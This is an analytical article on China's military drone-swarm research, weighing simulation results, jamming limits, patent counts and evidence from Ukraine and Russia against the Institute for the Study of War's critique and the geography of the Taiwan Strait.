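A crosswind of 10 metres per second would carry a drone 53 metres sideways in 5.3 seconds if the drone did not correct its course. Autopilots correct for steady wind, but gusts are harder to correct for, and light drones have little spare power to counter them.

The defenders need to exchange messages to share out the targets, because if all five see the same scene and follow the same rule, they will all pick the same "most vulnerable" attacker. If the messages don't arrive and each defender instead picks a target at random, they will chase an average of only 3.4 of the five attackers.

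Taiwan and the United States have no reason to fly their drones like pigeons. In the table, software designed for attackers that stay together would always have its drones hunt as a group. It would stop four attackers if they stayed together and two if they scattered.

An enemy that knew the hawks' rule of taking the easiest pigeon could also exploit it. The rule suits a hawk, which needs only one meal, but a defender has to stop every attacker that could do damage, and the easiest target may be the least dangerous one. An attacker could make a $2,500 decoy lag behind the group like an injured bird while the armed drones flew on. This tactic would probably occur quickly to anyone who has followed Russia's use of Gerbera drones as decoys.

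Later research has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making* (He, Huo and colleagues, 2022) already made the roles of attacker and defender depend on the situation in the fight. In *Hawk-rabbit game architecture for unmanned aerial vehicle swarm multi-target defense*, Yue and Zhang (2025) consider defenders protecting several sites without knowing which one the enemy will attack. They say their method pursues attackers more efficiently than the hawk-and-pigeon game, but this result also comes from a simulation and is little progress toward using such methods on real drones.

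Justin Bradley, an expert on autonomous systems at North Carolina State University, told Chin that the main challenge is getting these algorithms to work on real drones in realistic combat. The Chinese review of animal models also lists field tests as future work and calls for more detailed simulations to narrow the gap with reality. It cites a 2019 experiment in which Duan and colleagues flew quadcopters using a structure inspired by pigeon flocks, but flying in formation is much easier than fighting an enemy who is trying to break the formation up.

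### Why radio links are the main weakness

Bad sensors, wind and unexpected tactics also affect single drones, but losing radio links is a bigger problem for a swarm because its drones need them to cooperate. Each drone sees only part of the battlefield, as IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* explains, so the drones have to combine what they see. Without the links, drones lose track of targets that only other drones can see.

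Engineers can reduce radio traffic by limiting how many neighbours each drone exchanges messages with. One method in the Chinese review sets the limit at five, which would give a swarm of 96 drones at most 240 links instead of 4,560. But messages from one end of the swarm then have to pass through several drones to reach the other, and shooting down a few of them can split the swarm into groups that can't communicate.

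Links between neighbours are at least harder to jam than the link to a distant operator. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a signal from 100 m away arrives 10,000 times as strong as an equally powerful one from 10 km away. A jammer of power *J* matches the signal from a neighbouring drone of power *S*, at a distance *d*, when the jammer is this far away:

*D* = *d* × √(*J* / *S*)

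With a 100-watt jammer and 0.1-watt radios on drones 100 m apart, *D* is about 3.2 km. If the drones spread out to 500 m apart to search a larger area, it rises to about 16 km. (The formula assumes a clear line of sight, similar antennas and a jammer that puts all its power into the right channel. Frequency hopping would help the drones.)

So a swarm could probably stay in contact for most of its flight and then lose its links near the target, when it most needs to divide the work. It could bunch together to keep the links, but then it would search less ground and be easier to hit with a microwave weapon or a burst of gunfire.

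### HG-STR and the 100% claim

In May 2026 a team from Northwestern Polytechnical University and Xidian University published Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning (HG-STR), a method for swarms with poor communications. DroneXL (2026) reported that swarms using it achieved a 100% kill rate in simulation and could keep hunting after jamming cut their links. DroneXL was rightly sceptical, since a perfect score may show only that the simulation was too easy.

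The abstract of *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower figure, a 94% task success rate when the drones could communicate only over very short distances. The 100% may come from runs with better communications, or may count destroyed targets rather than completed tasks. Either way, 94% is the better figure to quote for a swarm with poor communications.

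HG-STR works roughly like this:

1. Each drone builds its own map of the drones, targets and search areas around it, and of how they relate to one another.
2. A memory keeps track of what the drone saw earlier, so that it doesn't change its plan whenever a target disappears behind a hill.
3. When the drone can reach others, the software picks out the most useful information from their messages.
4. The drone decides which target to go for and how much of its resources to commit, and a lower layer of software carries out the decision.

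The method completed 37.14% more tasks than traditional rule-based algorithms. If this is a proportional increase, it could mean completing 96% of tasks instead of 70%. The method also made decisions in milliseconds, an advantage for a drone flying at 30 m/s, while methods that optimise the whole swarm's plan at once took seconds.

Remembered positions can replace radio updates only for a short time. A truck travelling at 50 km/h could be anywhere within about 420 m of its last known position after 30 seconds. After two minutes it could be anywhere within 1.7 km, an area 16 times as large. Roads and terrain narrow this down, but the driver can hide the truck under a tree.

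Limiting the drones' communication range also simulates only fairly mild jamming. Drones that come close enough together can still communicate, while a strong jammer near the target might cut off even neighbouring drones. It could also disrupt satellite navigation, leaving the drones with uncertain estimates of their own positions as well as the enemy's. HG-STR is good evidence that Chinese researchers are working on the right problem, but only tests with real drones against a real jammer could show that they have solved it.

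### What the patent count measures

Chinese defence companies, military institutes and universities with military links published at least 930 patent applications on swarm intelligence between the start of 2022 and Chin's article in January 2026. About 60 appeared in the United States over the same period. DroneXL attributes all 60 to American engineers, but Chinese organisations filed at least 10 of them, so the gap between the two countries' own researchers is even larger than 930 to 60.

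The number of patent applications is good evidence of effort, because hundreds of applications require many paid researchers, and China's military-linked institutions evidently think the subject deserves them. It is much weaker evidence of ability, because an applicant doesn't have to show that an invention works in combat. The hawk-and-pigeon method could qualify after only a simulation. One line of research can also produce several applications, as Duan's group has shown. Chinese universities have often rewarded staff for patents, while an American defence company may prefer to keep a good algorithm secret.

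American tests show that patents can be a poor measure of ability. In October 2016, more than five years before the patent count begins, three American fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones, which practised making decisions together and repairing their formation. The review that Duan co-wrote lists this test in a table of American projects, along with a July 2021 test in which an American Coyote drone defeated a swarm of ten.

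Chinese military theorists have worried about the same gap between inventing something and using it well. In October 2024 a group of them compared AI to gunpowder, which China invented but many Chinese believe other countries turned into better weapons.

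## Whether the war in Ukraine supports China's bet on swarms

Ukraine and Russia have both used software-coordinated groups of drones in combat, but the documented groups had no more than eight drones. The war therefore provides little direct evidence about the swarms of 96 or 200 drones that Chinese engineers are testing. It provides more evidence about autonomy, a drone's ability to navigate, search or attack without instructions, which even a drone operating alone can have.

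### Ukraine's small groups

Swarmer, a Ukrainian-American company, has had early swarm software in combat since April 2024, its American chief executive, Alex Fink, told the news agency AFP for a May 2026 report published by Kyiv Post as *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality*. In a typical mission, one drone scouts the route and the bomber drones coordinate the timing of their attacks among themselves, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. People still choose the targets. Fink said the company did not trust software to judge whether a target is valid.

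By September 2025 one Ukrainian unit had used the system more than 100 times, usually with three drones, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). Other units had launched up to eight at once, and Swarmer had tested 25. A crew of three replaced the usual nine. That is still one person per drone when three are flying, but with 25 each person would manage more than eight. Most of the reduction in crew per drone therefore depends on group sizes reached only in tests.

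Swarmer's system could connect up to 690 units, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, but connecting drones is much easier than coordinating them. Some early missions overloaded the networks, SAN reports. The unit's 100 missions also involved only about 300 drone flights, while Russia's Center Group alone allowed itself 4,000 FPV drones a day. The missions show that soldiers find the software useful, but it is unclear whether it destroys more targets without a hit rate to compare with that of ordinary crews.

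By November 2026 Ukraine was using similar technology to deliver supplies. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026). The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator takes over each one for the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, though the ministry doesn't say how many deliveries it made or whether it also got more drones.

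This saves pilots a lot of time. If a flight takes 12 minutes and the operator flies only the last three, one person can keep four drones in the air. But the drones don't have to coordinate with each other, so this is closer to a queue than a swarm. The ministry calls them "invulnerable" to electronic warfare, but it also credits their performance under jamming to secure communications, so they still depend on a radio link.

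Andrii Lebedenko, a Ukrainian deputy commander-in-chief, told AFP that the swarm projects were "not large-scale" and that mass deployment was possible in the coming years.

### Russia's V2U

Russia's V2U attack drone may be the closest thing to an autonomous swarm that either army has used. Kateryna Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published by CSIS, describes a drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg, a range of 40–60 km, and an onboard computer with an Nvidia chip that lets it find and choose targets by itself.

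V2Us fly in groups of six or seven. If air defences hit one, the others take evasive action and then regroup, apparently without needing constant radio contact. Distinctive markings painted on their wings may let each drone's camera recognise the others, though Bondar cautions that this is an inference. If it's right, Russia has found a way around jamming, the main weakness of swarms, because a jammer can't block a camera. But the drones have to stay in sight of one another, which is harder at night or in fog, and wing markings can't be used to share a target's location.

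According to Bondar, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then made coordinated attacks. This is the best evidence that a group of drones has made its own decision in combat, but an operator could have redirected them. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-network modems, and only those from October and November had none.

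Bondar concluded in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Two months later, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Bondar and Matt Mande wrote that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", although Russia had come closest with the V2U. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the later one is safer to rely on. Even so, the V2U is an exception to Meduza's generalization that every drone in the war needs a human operator.

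Russia's more ambitious swarm project failed. In 2021 the company Kronshtadt presented Grom, a large drone that was supposed to control up to ten small ones and reassign their tasks in flight. By 2023 Kronshtadt was looking to a partner for the swarm software, and Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat. CETC, which makes Atlas, is a much stronger company, but Kronshtadt's failure is a good reason not to judge a swarm by its demonstrations.

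The newest Russian attacks involve autonomous drones but no visible coordination between them. A drone can find its own target without sharing it with the others. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv with self-guiding drones on 2 December 2026. A Ukrainian analyst it cites counted roughly 60 to 65 jet drones over Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours, and thinks Russia was using the city to test AI guidance.

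China is betting that it can both field drones in large numbers and coordinate them. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) describes Russia as having only the numbers and Ukraine as having only the coordination.

### The Institute for the Study of War's argument

The Institute for the Study of War thinks China is drawing the wrong conclusion from this record. It made the case in *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics*, published on 6 April 2026 (ISW, *Contemporary & Future War*).

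By the time Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the PLA had invested heavily in swarms and in large, sophisticated drones meant to survive their missions. Some of the large drones resemble the American Reaper, and PLA commentators often cite American operations as examples of how to use drones well. Officers therefore already had firm expectations about drone warfare when the invasion began.

Cheap, simple drones then proved effective in the war. Each technical advantage lasted only until the other side found a countermeasure, so armies that let small units improvise did better. Both sides experimented with swarms, but FPV drones continued to dominate.

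One of the institute's sources for this is an article in Small Wars Journal (2026), which quotes the American television programme *60 Minutes* as saying that both countries are close to attack swarms but "none got there yet". The same passage predicts "a massive advantage" for whichever country starts using them effectively, so it supports the PLA's hopes at least as well as the institute's doubts.

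According to the institute, PLA writers treat the FPV war as a passing stage. The institute's main evidence is a *PLA Daily* article of 25 March 2026. The writers recognised that jamming had limited drones in Ukraine and warned against relying too much on satellite links, but they concluded that AI would overcome these problems and that swarms would dominate the next stage.

China's equipment is further evidence of this. The *Sichuan*, a new amphibious assault ship with an electromagnetic catapult for launching aircraft, began sea trials in November 2025. A photograph from February 2026 shows it with what was probably a GJ-21, a large stealth drone. The PLA is also testing large cargo drones that could fly from its assault ships to supply troops on a beach. Chinese journal articles have proposed uncrewed boats to clear mines before a landing and an amphibious robot vehicle for fighting in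 cities. All of these are complex machines for specific jobs, and the institute thinks their designers expect them to survive.

Finally, the institute argues that Xi Jinping's purges have made it risky for officers to correct the mistake, because an officer who questions an official priority such as intelligentization could be prosecuted for disloyalty. Xi has expelled more than 100 officials from the PLA since 2022, and the Central Military Commission has shrunk from seven members to two, including Xi. About 60% of the senior officials he purged were operational commanders rather than political officers, and operational commanders are the people most likely to propose changes in how the PLA fights.

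The institute concedes that the PLA will probably field some cheap drones in a war and that the PLA's approach "may over time prove the better one". It thinks the war in Ukraine neither validates nor refutes China's expectations.

### How well the evidence supports it

Swarms and sophisticated drones are almost opposite bets, though the institute treats them as parts of one mistake. A stealth drone such as the GJ-21 has to survive because it is expensive, while a swarm is useful because it can lose drones and carry on. The *Sichuan* is therefore evidence that the PLA likes costly drones, not that it has misjudged swarms.

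PLA writers disagree with one another more than the institute's examples suggest. In March 2026 *PLA Daily* also ran the article on winning by quantity with small, mass-produced drones. Defense One reported in December 2024 that the PLA was seeking FPV drones as well as cheap, expendable drones for saturation attacks. The institute says its report isn't a comprehensive review of Chinese writing.

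The effect of the purges is plausible but hard to show. The 60% figure means little unless we know what share of all senior officers are operational commanders. If that share is also about 60%, Xi has purged them no more heavily than other senior officers. The institute also doesn't name any officer who lost a job for favouring cheap drones. The fastest Chinese response in Lee and Bondar's study, a counter-drone drill in October 2025, came after three years of purges.

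The institute sees the same problem in Russia, where "yes-men" avoid reporting bad news, but Russia still introduced fibre-optic drones before Ukraine did and created Rubikon. Russian officers had to change because they were at war. The PLA isn't under that pressure, so the institute's worry is more reasonable in peacetime than it would be a year into a war.

Even without a purge, political control could distort the lessons. The Global Taiwan Institute's *The Adaptation Battle* (2023) points out that a party's army will adapt foreign lessons to fit the demands of the party's leaders. Letting junior drone crews make more of their own decisions is probably the hardest lesson for such an army to accept. The Institute for the Study of War reports that some PLA sources have discussed doing this.

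The institute's signs that the PLA is changing course, such as mass training of FPV pilots and new FPV companies, measure how closely the PLA resembles the armies in Ukraine. A PLA that had correctly decided it needed something else to cross the Taiwan Strait would not show these signs.

### What the Taiwan Strait changes

FPV drones can't cross the 130 km strait by themselves, so an opening attack needs larger drones, or ships and aircraft to carry small ones. The PLA could shorten the distance by first capturing the Taiwanese-held Penghu islands, but these are about 50 km from Taiwan's main island, which is still too far for most FPV drones.

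Taiwan doesn't have this problem, because an invasion fleet would come to it. A landing ship moving at 28 km/h would spend its last 43 minutes within 20 km of the beach, where FPV crews on shore could attack it. The cheap drones that dominate in Ukraine would help Taiwan well before they helped the PLA.

The distance also makes it hard to control drones from the mainland. Radio signals of the kind that carry live video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually blocks them. For a drone and an antenna at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in metres, the longest possible link in kilometres is roughly:

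*d* = 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

If the drone flies at 100 m and the antenna stands on a 400 m hill, the link ends after about 124 km, just short of Taiwan. At 500 m the drone would regain contact, but Taiwan's radars could also detect it from much further away. The PLA can relay the signal through satellites or aircraft, but Taiwan and the United States would try to jam them or shoot them down. Without these links, the drones have to operate autonomously.

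A Geran-type drone can follow a plotted route to a fixed target such as an airfield, so it doesn't need a swarm. Mobile missile launchers are much harder to hit. A Geran-2 takes 42 minutes to cross the Taiwan Strait, and a truck moving at 50 km/h can drive 35 km in that time. Something has to search for the truck when the drones arrive, and several drones that share what they see can search faster than one. This is probably the best case for a Chinese swarm, but the fighting in Ukraine hasn't tested it, because drones there rarely have to search in large groups that far from their operators.

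PLA planning takes into account the distance across the strait. The Jamestown Foundation reports that in simulations of a war there, the PLA relied heavily on drones in successive phases that ended with precision airdrops to support a landing.

Geography gives the PLA less reason to neglect FPV drones once its troops are ashore. *A Defense of Taiwan with Ukrainian Characteristics* (Bailey and Kagan, 2024) points out that a successful invasion ends in ground combat, so some lessons from Ukraine would apply directly. Carrying the drones across the strait wouldn't be difficult. At 5 kg each with packaging, the 2,500 that a Ukrainian brigade needs in a month weigh 12.5 tonnes, or a few truckloads. The PLA would have trouble only if it had not trained the crews.

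### Jamming and the case for autonomy

*PLA Daily* was right that drones' reliance on human operators is a problem. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the link to the operator the critical weakness of today's drones, because jamming, terrain or distance can cut it. CSIS also estimates that one FPV strike takes three to six people. Russia and Ukraine have both responded by having software do more of the work, as *PLA Daily* expected.

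But most of that software goes into drones that operate individually. Russia's Molniya, a simple aircraft of foam and plywood, cost about $300 in its first version. Once the operator has locked on to a target, the drone can finish the attack without a radio link. According to Bondar, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 and only 400 Lancets, which cost around $50,000 each.

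This partly supports both sides of the argument. The institute is right that the cheap drone won, but that drone had AI on board, so low cost and AI aren't alternatives. Autonomy does help against jamming, as the PLA's writers say, but the Molniya gets that benefit without cooperating with any other drone. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose Ukrainian company specialises in drone autonomy, told AFP that swarms were "totally overhyped" and that autonomy mattered far more. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Russia's launch figures fit his view.

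RUSI warns against judging the value of swarms by their absence in Ukraine, partly because doing so ignores recent advances in software that lets one operator control several platforms. This is a fair point, since armies at war mostly use what already works. RUSI is less convincing when it calls Spider's Web "swarm-like" and a sign of the technology's potential. The operation relied on eighteen months of planning for the coordination that software would provide in a swarm, and Militarnyi notes that the drones weren't acting as a group.

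Another point in China's favour is that it has studied the war systematically. Lee and Bondar collected texts that show this, and CEPA, an American think tank, says Chinese officers have toured Russia's front line. The Institute for the Study of War disputes the conclusions the PLA has drawn, though not that it pays attention. More study won't correct those conclusions if officers look mainly for confirmation of what they already believe.

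### Bronk's doubts about copying Ukraine

Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at RUSI, thinks Western armies are learning too much from Ukraine's drones. In *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), Bronk argues that cheap quadcopters do so well there because conditions are unusual, with neither side controlling the air and thinly held lines stretching for more than 600 miles. A war in the Pacific would depend much more on combat aircraft, warships and missiles. Although China has the world's largest drone industry, Bronk observes that it has given priority to crewed combat aircraft and warships.

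Bronk was advising the United States, but most of this applies to China as well. If aircraft and missiles decide the war, the PLA loses little by having fewer FPV drones than Russia, and the institute's criticism matters less. Swarms would also matter less. Bronk told BFBS Forces News that drones don't replace high-end weapons but are increasingly needed to get them "through to target". The institute expects the PLA to use swarms in much the same way.

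One of Bronk's objections applies less to China. Western armies would face Russia, which has the best defences against drones in the world, according to a RUSI report summarised by Unmanned Airspace, whereas the PLA would face Taiwan, which was still planning its purchases of counter-drone systems in March 2026. Bronk also writes that many drones from Western start-ups failed in Ukraine because of jamming and harsh conditions, despite confident marketing. This objection applies fully to China, because no Chinese swarm has been through anything comparable.

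### What would settle the question

Swarms are hard to justify on cost wherever FPV drones can reach. A $480,000 swarm of 96 drones can destroy at most 96 targets if each drone attacks once. The same money buys 1,200 FPV drones at $400 each. If 20–40% of them succeed, as OSW's estimate implies, they destroy 240 to 480 targets.

However, those 1,200 drones would keep 400 crews busy for a day at three flights per crew, while one person could supervise the swarm. Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it has a stronger reason to want swarms than China, which has two million troops. The PLA would also be short of people in a landing, but only on the beach.

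Supporters of the PLA's bet would therefore have to show that swarms work where pilots or radio links can't. A convincing trial would send several dozen drones to search for moving launchers while an opposing force jammed them and shot some down. The PLA would repeat the trial with the same drones flying separate, preplanned searches. If the swarm didn't find and hit clearly more launchers than the separate drones did, the software wouldn't be worth its cost. Combat results from Ukraine would be even better evidence, particularly if groups of 25 or more drones became routine and their hit rates were public.

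The institute would have to show that the PLA is neglecting cheap drones out of habit or fear rather than because of the strait's geography. The amphibious brigades that would land first offer a test, since they would need FPV drones within hours of reaching the beach. If they still have few trained FPV crews in a year or two, while money keeps going to stealth drones and swarm trucks, geography won't explain the neglect.
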